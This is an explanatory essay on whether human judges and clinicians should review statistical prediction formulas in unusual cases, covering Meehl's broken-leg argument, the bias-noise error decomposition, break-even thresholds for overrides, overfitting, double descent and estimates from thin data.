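# Human judgement and algorithmic prediction in unusual cases: bias, overfitting, noise and the case for human review

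## The dispute and the terms it needs

Courts, hospitals, banks and employers often have to predict what a person will do or what will happen to them. An expert can study the case and form a judgement, or a statistical formula can combine a fixed set of recorded facts into a score. Researchers have compared these two methods since the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954, and the formulas have usually been more accurate on average. The remaining dispute is about unusual cases. Many people who accept the general result still want a human being to review a formula's recommendations, because they expect the formula to go wrong in such cases.

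After police in the United States arrest someone, a judge must decide whether to release that person until trial, and on what conditions. The judge may hear from the prosecution, the defence and the victims, read the arresting officer's report, and learn about the defendant's family, job, housing and health. The judge uses this information to assess how likely the defendant is to miss court or commit another offence.

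The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a formula that Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use statewide, needs only nine facts. Those listed in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) include age at arrest, a pending charge, a prior violent conviction and missed court dates in the past two years. A fixed point system turns the answers into a score for failure to appear, a score for a new arrest, and a flag for a new violent arrest. Two defendants with the same answers get the same results, however else they differ. The judge may consider the scores but always makes the final decision, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*.

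*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, uses symbols to describe how a judge's prediction differs from a formula's. The formula's prediction of an outcome Y is f(X), where X stands for the recorded facts. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε). U stands for relevant facts that the judge can use but the formula does not receive, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. ε stands for influences that can mislead the judge because they carry little or no information about Y, such as the judge's fatigue.

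The argument for human review rests on the claims that predictive models fail in unusual cases and that people do better in those cases. These claims need separate tests because even if a formula predicts badly for a defendant whose history is unlike anyone else's, a judge may predict worse.

Lawyers have good reasons for the second claim. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues that judges should decide individually when highly relevant information, including morally relevant information, is not readily available to an algorithm, or when algorithms miss informative factors for other reasons, though it allows that fixed rules may still be preferable in most cases. Even the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a strong advocate of algorithms, granted people a role as a fail-safe. Relihan, in *Should algorithms be in the driver's seat?*, reports an example Kahneman gave at a 2018 conference,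 in which a bank's algorithm approves a loan and an employee steps in after noticing that the applicant was once arrested for fraud. Kahneman added that such cases are rare and that people override algorithms too often. Legislators and courts have been less cautious. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard on which every legal regime relies, so a good deal of law already depends on the second claim.

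### What a predictive model does

A predictive model is a rule that turns facts about a case into an estimate of an outcome. Its developers start with training data, which consists of past cases with known outcomes. Each case includes recorded facts, called features, and the outcome, often called the label. A fitting procedure then adjusts the model's weights or rules to bring its predictions close to the known outcomes, and the finished model applies those weights or rules to new cases.

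The PSA's developers worked from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the developers appear to have estimated the weights by logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, and rounded them to whole numbers to make scoring easier. Machine learning, in which a computer fits many versions of f and keeps the one with the smallest prediction error, is still rare in criminal risk assessment. Both methods follow a similar logic, giving a new case the prediction that suited past cases with similar features.

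That logic is weakest in an edge case. BSI's *Edge case* (2022), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, restricts the term to a rare but plausible value of a single parameter and uses "corner case" for a combination of such values. The argument over human review needs a wider definition, so here an edge case is one unlike most of those a model learned from, or one with a decisive feature missing from the model's inputs. A first-time defendant aged 83 would be an edge case for most pretrial formulas. So would a 24-year-old with an ordinary record who has just bought a one-way ticket abroad. A computer could flag the 83-year-old as unusual from the recorded facts, but not the 24-year-old, because those facts would not include the ticket.

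Overfitting means fitting accidental features of the training data, which makes predictions on new cases worse. The law review notice *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* gives an extreme example from the science writer Janelle Shane, in which a model trained on the names of eight ice cream flavours learns only to repeat them. Camerer (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics*, raises the possibility that human judgement also overfits, because nothing in it naturally penalises overfitting.

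Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for this problem, gives the example of a medical model trained on patients from a few hospitals and then used in others. If the shift is large enough, cases that are routine at the new hospital can be edge cases for the model.

### Bias and noise

"Bias" has two meanings in this debate. Statistical bias is error that runs in the same direction across many predictions. Collins, in *Noise*, gives the example of a bathroom scale that always reads four kilograms too heavy. Unfair bias is systematically worse treatment, or worse predictions, for one group of people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research showing that a tool which treats women like men may overpredict women's reoffending, which is both a statistical bias within one group and unfair to its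 members. A formula can also be unfair without being statistically biased overall, as may happen when it rates one group too high and another too low by the same amount. Psychologists also use the term "cognitive biases" for mental shortcuts that lead people into error. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, argues that algorithms can eliminate those shortcuts and still perpetuate discrimination, for instance when discrimination has shaped their inputs.

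Writers use "noise" to mean at least four things. In their book *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein mean unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. Some judges are generally harsher than others, some are harsh only towards certain crimes, and any judge may decide differently on a different day. An organisation can measure this variation without knowing the right answer, by giving the same file to several employees (a "noise audit"). It is best to keep "noise" for this meaning and give the other three their own names.

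Irreducible uncertainty is variation in outcomes that no predictor could remove using the available data. The Fragile Families Challenge gives some idea of how large it can be. The contest's organisers gave 160 teams data on thousands of families, collected from a child's birth to the age of nine, and asked them to predict outcomes when the child was 15. No team did well. The blog Conversable Economist, drawing on an essay by Sunstein, reports that the submissions predicted one another much better than they predicted the actual outcomes. Better data might have improved the predictions, so the definition refers to the available data.

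Errors in training labels are a separate problem, in which the recorded outcome is wrong or stands in for something else. The PSA predicts new arrests, but some people commit crimes without being arrested, and police arrest some people who have committed none. Random errors of this kind make the pattern harder for a model to learn, while errors that follow the habits of the police bias the model, because it reproduces those habits.

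Model variance is how much a prediction for one case changes when developers retrain the model on slightly different data or with a different random start. The related term predictive multiplicity means that several equally accurate models give different predictions for the same person. In the field experiment reported in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), researchers used this multiplicity by randomly choosing which of two equally accurate models' scores a college admissions reader would see.

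These distinctions matter for Kahneman's best-known claim about machines, which he made at the 2018 conference: "The big advantage that algorithms have over humans is that they don't have noise." He explained that an algorithm given the same problem twice produces the same output. In *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*, Kahneman (2019) concluded that organisations should replace people with algorithms whenever possible, since even a mediocre algorithm can beat people merely by removing their noise.

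The claim is true almost by definition for a finished formula with no random step, provided that people don't do the arithmetic. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research strictly prohibits scoring the PSA by hand, to avoid human error, in its *PSA Requirements* (2022). But the claim covers only noise in judgement. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* objects that an overfitted model copies the noise in its training data, and that random steps in training can produce different models from identical data. A defendant's score could therefore depend on which of those models the court happened to buy, and running the formula twice would not reveal that arbitrariness.

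### The error equation

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein measure total error by the mean squared error: take each judgement's distance from the correct answer, square it, and average the squares. They then use an old statistical identity, which Kahneman called "completely trivial" but extremely important in an interview with Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

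Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors around that average. The mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. Suppose one judgement is 7 points too high and another is 3 points too low. The average error is 2, and each error is 5 points from that average. The squared errors are 49 and 9, with a mean of 29, which equals 2² + 5². The identity always holds because the deviations from the average sum to zero, so the cross-term between bias and noise is also zero.

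The machine-learning version has a third term. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, derive it for a prediction at one fixed point, averaged over all the training sets that developers might have drawn:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + irreducible uncertainty

Variance here is model variance, which replaces noise² in the first equation and measures how predictions vary with the training sample rather than with the judge or the day. Bandeira and colleagues note that it grows when the new case lies far from the training data, so even this general equation gives a reason to expect larger errors in unusual cases. The third term appears because the equation compares predictions with actual outcomes, which scatter even around a perfect estimate. If judge and formula have the same information, this term adds the same amount to the error of both and cannot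 change which is more accurate. A judge who knows something relevant that the formula lacks faces less uncertainty, and much of the argument for human review depends on how often judges have such knowledge.

Both equations apply to squared errors on a numerical scale. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) points out that errors in yes-or-no classification do not divide as cleanly into components. The equations therefore describe a risk estimate better than they describe the decision to release or detain.

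An invented example shows how both sides of the dispute can be right. A person and a formula estimate the risk that defendants will miss court, and the true risk is known. Bias and noise are measured in percentage points, and error is bias squared plus noise squared. The person has a bias of 2 and noise of 5 in every kind of case, which gives an error of 29. The formula has no noise, but its bias is 4 in ordinary cases and 8 in unusual ones, which gives errors of 16 and 64. If p is the share of unusual cases, the formula's overall error is 16(1 − p) + 64p, which equals the person's when p is 13/48, or about 27%. When unusual cases are rarer than that, the formula is more accurate overall, even though the person is more accurate in the unusual cases.

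| Share of unusual cases | Person decides all | Formula decides all | Formula decides ordinary cases, person unusual ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29 | 16.5 | 16.1 |
| 5% | 29 | 18.4 | 16.7 |
| 27% | 29 | 29.0 | 19.5 |
| 50% | 29 | 40.0 | 22.5 |

When fewer than 27% of cases are unusual, the formula is the better choice for deciding every case, yet the person is still better on the unusual ones, however few there are. Giving the person only those cases, as in the last column, produces the lowest error under two assumptions. The first is that the person is as consistent in unusual cases as in familiar ones. If the person's noise rises from 5 to 8 in unusual cases, the error there becomes 4 + 64 = 68, and the formula does better on those cases too. The second is that somebody can tell which cases are unusual. Moving an unusual case from the formula to the person lowers squared error by 35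 points, while moving an ordinary one raises it by 13, so overrides reduce the total error only if more than about 27% of them fall on unusual cases.

Average accuracy can settle very little of this dispute. When 1% of cases are unusual and the formula's error on them is four times its normal error, its overall error rises only from 16 to 16.5. Rare outcomes cause a similar problem. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time. Researchers can measure accuracy on unusual cases separately, but if these make up 1% of cases, a study of 1,000 defendants contains only about ten. Reports of spectacular failures provide more examples, but they don't show how often such failures happen or whether a person would have avoided them. Records of real overrides are the most relevant evidence,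 but they are incomplete, because a court that detains a defendant never finds out whether that defendant would have returned to court.

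## Meehl's argument: why the formula wins on average and when an exception justifies an override

The belief that unusual people need individual judgement is older than any pretrial formula. In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport criticised the use of statistical tables to predict what one person will do. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, Allport wrote, it does not follow that this delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending. Allport argued that he either will or won't, and that someone who knew all the causes at work in his life could say which. Ten years later the epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered a similar complaint from doctors. Hill argued that if every patient were unique, doctors' own judgement would have no basis either, because they choose treatments by what happened to earlier patients. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025)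 quotes both men and places Paul Meehl between them, though closer to Hill.

In 1954, Meehl narrowed the dispute to questions that evidence could settle. These were about what a person will do after some action, such as whether an applicant will succeed at law school if admitted or whether a prisoner will reoffend if paroled. Each question had a short list of possible answers, often just yes or no. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

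The clinician and the formula also had to use the same data. These could include test scores, interviews and life histories, and a clinician might have to collect them, for instance by recording a patient's expression. Meehl compared only how well each method combined the data into a prediction. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, stress another of his ground rules, that overfitting must not inflate the formula's score. Researchers can ensure this by testing the formula on new cases, or by giving every factor equal weight instead of fitting the weights. The method with the better average score over all the cases wins.

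Meehl sided with the formula on that question, but with reservations that later summaries often omit. According to the extracts in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl found 16 to 20 relevant studies, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. Nearly all the studies were about predicting reoffending, recovery from psychosis or success in training, so he declined to generalise further. He also complained that they revealed little about how skilled the clinicians were. Later meta-analyses, covering far more studies and subjects, mostly support his conclusion.

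### The broken leg

Meehl's most famous example concerns a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. This Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will put the chance of a visit near zero, but the prediction from an actuarial table will still be 90%, because the table does not include broken legs. A broken-leg cue is any such rare, decisive fact that a person sees and the formula does not use.

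Meehl accepted that a clinician should overrule the table here, and that clinicians might have a talent for noticing such exceptions. But he thought their predictions should still be scored, and his book closes with the warning that "always the actuary will have the final word". A clinician who says "this one is different" is making a prediction, and we can count how often such predictions come true. Meehl advised ignoring the clinician if they come true less often than the table's.

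Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, argue that exceptions matter even when they are rare. A wrong prediction matters to the patient, however unusual the case, and many different facts, each of them rare, could together affect a sizeable share of cases. But they object to extending the example of the broken leg to judgements of human character. Anyone can see a hip cast, and everyone knows that it keeps its wearer at home. A parole board that departs from a formula usually has neither a fact so easy to observe nor a link so well established. Its special fact may be an impression from an interview, and the link between that impression and future crime may be only a theory.

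Such doubts compound. Suppose a formula puts a defendant's risk of missing court at 10%, but the judge suspects a plan to flee. Suppose also that such suspicions are correct 60% of the time, that 70% of defendants with such plans flee, and that the risk for everyone else stays at 10%. The defendant's risk is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 46%. The judge's suspicion is important because it more than quadruples the estimated risk, but a prediction that this defendant will miss court would still be wrong more often than right.

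### Why averages favour the formula

Many professionals feel that they can see things a formula misses. Recht argues that any such advantage rarely shows up in the results because humans and formulas are compared on their average performance. He makes this precise by adapting an argument that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945.

Let y be 1 if a defendant misses court and 0 if not. Let p be the predicted risk, and let S(p, y) be the penalty for predicting p when the outcome is y. The average penalty over N defendants is

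average penalty = (1/N) × Σ S(pᵢ, yᵢ)

Next, group the defendants who have identical features x. Under Meehl's rules a prediction may depend only on those features, so everyone in a group receives the same prediction, p(x). Write n(x) for the number of people in the group and q(x) for the share of them who missed court. That share incurs the penalty S(p(x), 1), and the rest of the group incurs S(p(x), 0). Adding up the groups gives

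average penalty = Σₓ [n(x)/N] × {q(x) · S(p(x), 1) + [1 − q(x)] · S(p(x), 0)}

Each group's prediction appears only in that group's term, so minimising each term separately gives the best predictor. Apart from the prediction and the penalty rule, the expression in curly brackets contains only the group's outcome rate, q(x). For a given penalty rule, the best prediction for a group therefore depends only on that rate.

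A common penalty is the Brier score, (p − y)². With q for the group's rate, the expression in curly brackets becomes

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) is the uncertainty that no one can reduce using only these features. The other term is zero only when p equals q, so the best forecast is the group's rate.

If 20 of 100 defendants with the same features miss court, a formula that gives each of them a 20% risk has an average penalty of 0.16. A judge who gives half of them 10% and half 30%, for reasons unrelated to the outcome, also averages 20% but has an average penalty of 0.17. The extra 0.01 is the square of the judge's noise, which is 0.1.

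Recht calls this result metrical determinism, meaning that the choice of scoring rule determines the best way to decide. He argues that once both sides accept scoring by averages, statistical rules are more accurate than clinical intuition "almost by definition".

The algebra identifies the best possible prediction, but it doesn't show that any real formula achieves it or that any real judge falls short. Nobody knows q(x) until the outcomes are in, so a formula has to use the rate among past cases. Recht himself warns that a formula may have too few features to predict well or too many to find consistent patterns, and that missing data cause further trouble. A judge with a good sense of the true rates could beat such a formula. The evidence that this seldom happens comes from empirical studies, and it is stronger because clinicians in most of them had more information than the formula, as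 Grove and Meehl report.

### What the contest leaves out

The derivation holds the features fixed, so it excludes cases like the broken leg. Suppose that 5 of the 100 defendants have bought one-way tickets abroad and that all 5 miss court. A judge who knows about the tickets gives these 5 a 100% chance of missing court and leaves the other 95 at 20%. The average penalty falls to 0.128, lower than any prediction from the original features could achieve. A formula with an extra field for tickets would do slightly better, at 0.126, because it would also lower the estimate for the other 95 to about 16%.

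Dawes and colleagues recommend adding such fields. If clinicians believe a fact matters, developers can add it to the formula and test whether it does, even if the fact is only how much an interviewer liked the applicant. Dawes and colleagues apply the same reasoning to two medical studies in which doctors beat a formula. The doctors in both studies had seen the patients in person and may have noticed useful signs that the formula lacked. One of the formulas was APACHE-II, a scoring system for critically ill patients, whose successor later predicted survival in intensive care better than doctors did.

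Adding fields to the data helps only with facts that recur. A fact that appears once in 10,000 cases gives developers almost no data for estimating a rate. Combinations of ordinary facts can also have too few cases, because ten yes-or-no facts define 1,024 groups, as Grove and Meehl note. A broader group gives a steadier rate but ignores more of what is known about the person. Grove and Meehl give the example of Meehl's own chance of dying within a year, which rises or falls as an actuary takes account of his age, his damaged heart valve and his daily five-mile walk. Each figure is a correct rate for some group, and no formula determines which group to use. People will therefore keep encountering facts that no table covers. A court could still add one general field for whether the judge thinks the case is exceptional and count how often the judge is right, which is the count Meehl asked for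 in 1954.

Outcome rates also change. Recht observes that if new cases are completely unlike past ones, neither the clinician nor the actuary has a basis for prediction. Gradual change is a more practical worry. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems because the predictions become less accurate over time, whereas medical risk scores may stay the same for decades despite becoming ineffective within years.

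Dawes and colleagues reply that a formula is easier to correct than a clinician, who often doesn't learn how a prediction turned out. They cite the statistician Donald Rubin's work on predicting students' grades at 82 law schools over three years. Rubin moved each school's weights part of the way towards the average across schools. The adjusted weights generally predicted new students' grades better than either the school's own weights from the year before or the average weights. Formulas can be improved in this way, but many hospitals and courts use ones that nobody has updated.

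Recht also points out that doctors and trial judges often consider benefits that no actuarial evaluation includes. A judge might release a defendant partly so that a child can stay with a parent, but a score that counts only missed court dates leaves out the benefit to the child. He adds that heavy reliance on formulas can erode practitioners' expertise and make them complacent. These are serious reasons to keep people in charge of decisions, but they don't show that people predict better in unusual cases.

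### When to depart from the formula

Meehl never proposed to do away with clinicians. According to Recht, he corrected that misreading in a 1957 paper, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, and again in 1986. Grove and Meehl cite the 1957 paper to support their advice that clinicians can occasionally improve on an equation, in clear broken-leg cases, but should set a high threshold for overriding it.

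When a person and a formula disagree about a yes-or-no outcome, exactly one of them is right. Overrides therefore increase the number of correct predictions only if the person is right in more than half of them, which makes 50% the lowest defensible threshold. Grove and Meehl argue that if clinicians made good exceptions, they would beat the formula overall. Studies show that they do not, so Grove and Meehl conclude that clinicians' exceptions must usually be mistaken.

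That conclusion is too quick, as the same paper acknowledges, because most disagreements may have nothing to do with a special fact. The clinician may weigh the formula's own facts badly, or weigh them differently from one day to the next. Suppose a clinician and a formula disagree in 100 cases. In 20, the clinician has spotted a special fact and is right 16 times. In the other 80, the clinician has been inconsistent and is right 28 times. The clinician is right in only 44 of the 100, even though 80% of the deliberate exceptions were correct. Banning those exceptions would make this clinician less accurate. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement.

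There is still good reason to expect people to see too many exceptions. Grove and Meehl mainly blame selective memory. Clinicians remember the times they could have prevented a formula's mistake and forget that overriding the formula by the same policy would have introduced mistakes in other cases. Hindsight makes this worse. When a parolee falls in with old friends and commits a crime, the friends seem to explain it, but nobody counts the parolees who met old friends and stayed out of trouble. Dawes and colleagues argue that people mistake their ability to explain an outcome afterwards for an ability to predict it.

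A feature can also look exceptional because the observer sees it only in cases that the formula would reject. The psychology department at the University of Oregon set a cut-off for graduate applicants based on grades and test scores. Dawes and colleagues describe how Robyn Dawes secretly broke the rule, passing on to the admissions committee any applicant below the cut-off who seemed to have a strength not reflected in their grades and scores. The other members never noticed, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For every such applicant, someone above the cut-off had a comparable strength and better grades and scores. The ratings show whom the committee preferred, but not who would have done well in the programme.

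Expertise may make people more likely to override a formula. In a 1986 experiment by Hal Arkes, Dawes and Caryn Christensen, participants picked which of two baseball players had won a season's most valuable player award. The researchers told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Participants who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups averaged fewer correct answers than the 14 they would have got by always following the rule. Dawes and colleagues, who report the experiment, concede that researchers had tried this kind of test in only a few settings.

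### The break-even rule

The requirement to be right more than half the time does not reveal how good a person must be at recognising exceptions. Let g be the average gain when someone treats a real exception as an exception, and c the average cost when someone does the same to an ordinary case. If s is the share of these interventions that fall on real exceptions, they help on balance when s × g is greater than (1 − s) × c. Rearranged, this gives

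s > c / (g + c)

Suppose that 1,000 cases have yes-or-no outcomes and 10 of them are real exceptions. The formula is right in 90% of the 990 ordinary cases but in only 10% of the exceptions, so it makes 892 correct predictions. A reviewer spots 8 of the exceptions and predicts all 8 correctly. The formula would have got 0.8 of them right on average, so the reviewer gains 7.2 correct predictions, or 0.9 for each exception spotted.

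If the reviewer mistakes an ordinary case for an exception and reverses the formula's prediction, the chance of being right falls from 90% to 10%, a loss of 0.8. Nine such mistakes add up to a loss of 7.2, which cancels the gain from the eight real exceptions. The reviewer has then been right about 8 of the 17 cases treated as exceptions, or about 47%, which matches the rule's threshold of 0.8/(0.9 + 0.8).

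This is consistent with the requirement to be right more than half the time. Among the 8 real exceptions, the formula is right in 0.8 cases on average, and the reviewer overrides it only in the other 7.2. The reviewer also overrides it in all 9 false exceptions, and 0.9 of those overrides are correct by luck. That makes 8.1 correct overrides out of 16.2, exactly half. The example also favours the reviewer by assuming knowledge of the outcome in every exception spotted. Someone who reversed the formula in all 8 real exceptions would be right in only 90% of them, for an average gain of 0.8 correct predictions per case, and would need half of all interventions to be on real exceptions to break even.

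When exceptions are rarer, the reviewer must make fewer mistakes for overrides to improve on the formula. In each row below, the reviewer spots 80% of the exceptions and decides those cases correctly.

| Real exceptions per 1,000 cases | Correct predictions gained | False exceptions that cancel the gain | As a share of ordinary cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.2 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 50 | 36 | 45 | 4.7% |
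| 100 | 72 | 90 | 10% |

When there are only 10 exceptions, a reviewer who misjudges 1% of ordinary cases does slightly more harm than good. At 3%, the number of correct predictions falls from 892 to about 875. Even a reviewer who misjudged no ordinary cases would raise the number only from 892 to 899. If many different rare facts together account for a sizeable group of cases, as Grove and Meehl allow, both the possible benefit and the room for error increase.

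So far every mistake has counted equally. Suppose instead that a missed court date does five times as much harm as a needless detention, and that the formula has predicted that a defendant will return to court. Detaining an ordinary defendant has a 90% chance of causing 1 unit of harm and a 10% chance of preventing 5 units, for an average net harm of 0.4 units. Detaining a real exception prevents 4.5 units on average. The break-even share of real exceptions is 0.4/(0.4 + 4.5), or about 8%, so overriding the formula to detain defendants reduces harm overall if more than about 8% of them are real exceptions.

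The stakes are reversed for releases. If the formula predicts that a defendant will miss court and the judge releases the defendant anyway, a false exception loses 4.4 units and a real one gains only 0.9. At least 83% of these releases must therefore be real exceptions for the overrides to be justified. A judge who is equally good at spotting both kinds of exception could be right to override the formula freely to detain defendants but almost never to release them.

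High stakes alone do not make a case exceptional. Recht's penalty S can count some mistakes more heavily than others, and a formula that uses the five-to-one penalty will recommend detention for any group whose risk is above one in six. If a court's formula recommends detention only above 50%, a judge may have good reason to detain a defendant whose risk is 30%. But the same reason applies to every defendant at 30%, so the court can lower the cut-off for all of them.

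## How overfitting, thin data, bias and change cause errors in unusual cases

The case for letting people override a formula is stronger if the formula is much less accurate in unusual cases than in ordinary ones. Overfitting, scarce data and reliance on misleading clues tend to widen that gap. But if the formula predicts a badly chosen outcome, or the world has changed, it can be just as inaccurate in ordinary cases, and a reviewer who checks only unusual ones will then miss most of the errors.

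### Overfitting and the held-out test

Suppose a lender wants to predict default from a borrower's debt, measured in years of income. The true default rate is 10% for people with no debt and rises by 10 percentage points for each year of income they owe. The lender doesn't know this and has only four small samples of past borrowers, in which 12%, 18%, 32% and 38% defaulted. A straight line fitted to these figures misses all of them slightly. A cubic curve has four adjustable numbers, so it can pass through all four points.

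| Debt (years of income) | True default rate | Lender's data | Straight line | Cubic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 12% | 11.2% | 12% |
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 20.4% | 18% |
| 2 | 30% | 32% | 29.6% | 32% |
| 2.5 | 35% | none | 34.2% | 37% |
| 3 | 40% | 38% | 38.8% | 38% |
| 4 | 50% | none | 48.0% | 20% |

The cubic has no error on the training data, yet the line is closer to the truth in every row. For borrowers with debts in the usual range, the cubic is never wrong by more than about 2.4 points. For someone who owes four years' income it is wrong by 30, and for someone who owes five it predicts a default rate below zero. Overfitting therefore causes its largest errors here at the edge of the data. The line does well at four years partly by luck, because the true relationship stays straight. If defaults jumped once debts passed three years' income, the line would fail too, and the lender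 could not foresee this from its data.

Developers usually check for overfitting with a held-out test. They set aside some past cases at random, fit the model to the rest, and compare its error on the two sets. A much larger error on the held-out cases suggests overfitting. But a random sample contains few unusual cases, and developers normally average the errors. If all the held-out borrowers owed less than three years' income, the test would show the cubic's small errors and miss the large one.

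Another safeguard is regularisation, which penalises complex or extreme models during fitting. It reduces model variance but adds some statistical bias. *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (2023) shows that even the best choice of penalty can leave systematic errors. Machine-learning forecasts of company earnings had almost no bias one year ahead but overreacted strongly two years ahead, a pattern that economists usually take as evidence of human psychology.

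### Very large models and rare types

As a model becomes more flexible, its error on new cases can fall, rise and then fall again. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) reported this pattern in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* and named it double descent. The textbook account includes only the first fall and the rise, which form a U-shaped curve, and holds that a model that fits its training data perfectly must be overfitted. Belkin and colleagues trained models to recognise handwritten digits from 10,000 examples and varied the number of features the models could use. The worst model had 10,000 features, just enough to fit every example, and was useless on new digits. With more features, the error fell again, eventually below the lowest point of the U.

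Their explanation is that a model with barely enough flexibility to fit the data can do so in only a few ways, and may have to swing wildly between the points, as the cubic does. A much larger model can fit the same points in many ways, and common training methods tend to produce a smooth fit. In a small demonstration with 10 data points, a model with 4,000 features produced a visibly smoother curve through them than a model with 40.

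So a model that fits its training data perfectly may still predict well. But the second descent is a fall in average error on new cases that resemble the training data. For cases that don't, smoothness is only an assumption. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) analysed a related family of very large models mathematically. Two models that differed only in their random starting weights had the same error on ordinary cases, but a small shift in the inputs, chosen to exploit one model's weaknesses, could triple that model's error and barely affect the other's.

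Economists still disagree about whether very complex models help when the data are mostly noise. Bryan Kelly and co-authors claim that extremely complex models predict stock returns better than simple ones (Advisor Perspectives, 2025), but at least six papers have challenged the claim. Goto (2025) cites a finding that adding columns of random numbers to the inputs can improve forecasts of company earnings and economic growth.

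Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that rare cases are a reason to fit a model to its data exactly. A collection of bird photographs, for example, includes many species, angles and backgrounds, and some of these types appear only once. On Feldman's definition, a model has memorised an example if it labels the example correctly after training on it but would probably have mislabelled it otherwise. When a type has appeared only once, there is no way to tell from the data whether it will appear again. The best policy is to memorise every such example, because leaving one out causes avoidable errors if its type returns, even though there is no gain from memorising those that never do.

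Feldman calculates how much error a learner adds by not fitting examples that are the only one of their type. The calculation uses 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 types, where the second most common type is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent as the first, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their type. With ten possible labels, the best achievable error is about 15%, and not fitting those single examples adds about 7 percentage points. Feldman also points to training methods that protect privacy by limiting memorisation. In one comparison, such a method cut accuracy at reading house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. Accuracy can fall further for less common groups.

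The argument works best when every case of a type has the same correct answer, as with photographs of one species. It is much weaker for defendants, because much of the outcome depends on chance rather than on the recorded facts. Suppose that 20% of some rare type of defendant miss court, and that a model has seen one of them. If it memorises that person's outcome, it will give the next one a risk of either 0% or 100%. Its average Brier score will be 0.32, twice the 0.16 it would get by predicting 20%. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, likewise warns that memorisation may make a model worse when many labels are wrong.

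### Thin data

A model that avoids memorising single cases must estimate a rate from however many similar cases it has. If a share q of a large population has some outcome, the rate in a random sample of n people typically differs from q by about one standard error:

standard error = √[q(1 − q)/n]

Suppose again that the true rate of missed court dates is 20%. The standard error of the estimated rate is 8.9 percentage points with 20 past cases and 0.28 with 20,000. A thousand times as much data makes the estimate about 32 times as precise.

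An error of that size can change decisions. If a court detains groups whose estimated risk is above 30%, about 9% of samples of 20 will put this group above that threshold, because 7 or more of the 20 people happened to miss court. With samples of 20,000, this would practically never happen. Small samples can also understate the risk of rare outcomes. If the true rate is 5%, about 36% of samples of 20 contain no missed dates, and a formula that used the sample rate as its estimate would put the risk at zero.

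Average scores barely reveal the problem, because the sampling error adds only its square, 0.008, to the small group's unavoidable Brier score of 0.16.

The usual remedy is to pull each group's estimate towards the overall rate, as Rubin did with the law schools, and to pull harder when the group is small. One version gives the group's own rate a weight of n/(n + k), where n is the number of past cases in the group and k sets the strength of the pull. Suppose k is 80, the overall rate is 20%, and half the members of some group miss court. The estimate for that group is 49.9% if it has 20,000 past cases, but 26% if it has only 20. The adjustment usually reduces total error, since most small groups are not very different from everyone else, but it treats the few that really are different as if they were nearly average.

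Judges have thin data too. A judge who relied only on experience with three such defendants would have a standard error of 23 points. A person can do better than the formula only by knowing something besides the count, such as that an 83-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease is unlikely to flee the country.

### Weak signals: the evidence from trading

Even a large dataset can contain little useful information if outcomes depend mostly on chance. Vasant Dhar has worked with this problem for decades. He left academia in 1994 to bring machine learning to Wall Street and later founded SCT Capital, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm (Sincere, *My Interview with AI Expert, Author, and Professor Vasant Dhar*). Drawing on 20 years of this work, Dhar and Yu (2020, *On the Stability of Machine Learning Models*) found that simple models were stable but did not work, while complex ones sometimes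 worked but were unstable. They expect that leaving a few extreme days of the financial crisis out of the training data would produce a different model.

Dhar and Yu studied this under controlled conditions by altering the labels in a public dataset on forest types so that a chosen share of the outcomes followed a learnable pattern and the rest were random. They also varied how common the rarer outcome was, and trained 20 decision trees on resampled data for each combination. When the two outcomes were equally common, the trees beat chance even if no more than 5% of the outcomes followed the pattern. When the rarer outcome made up 2% of cases, about 40% of the outcomes had to follow the pattern for the trees to beat chance, and when the rarer outcome made up 1%, about half had to.

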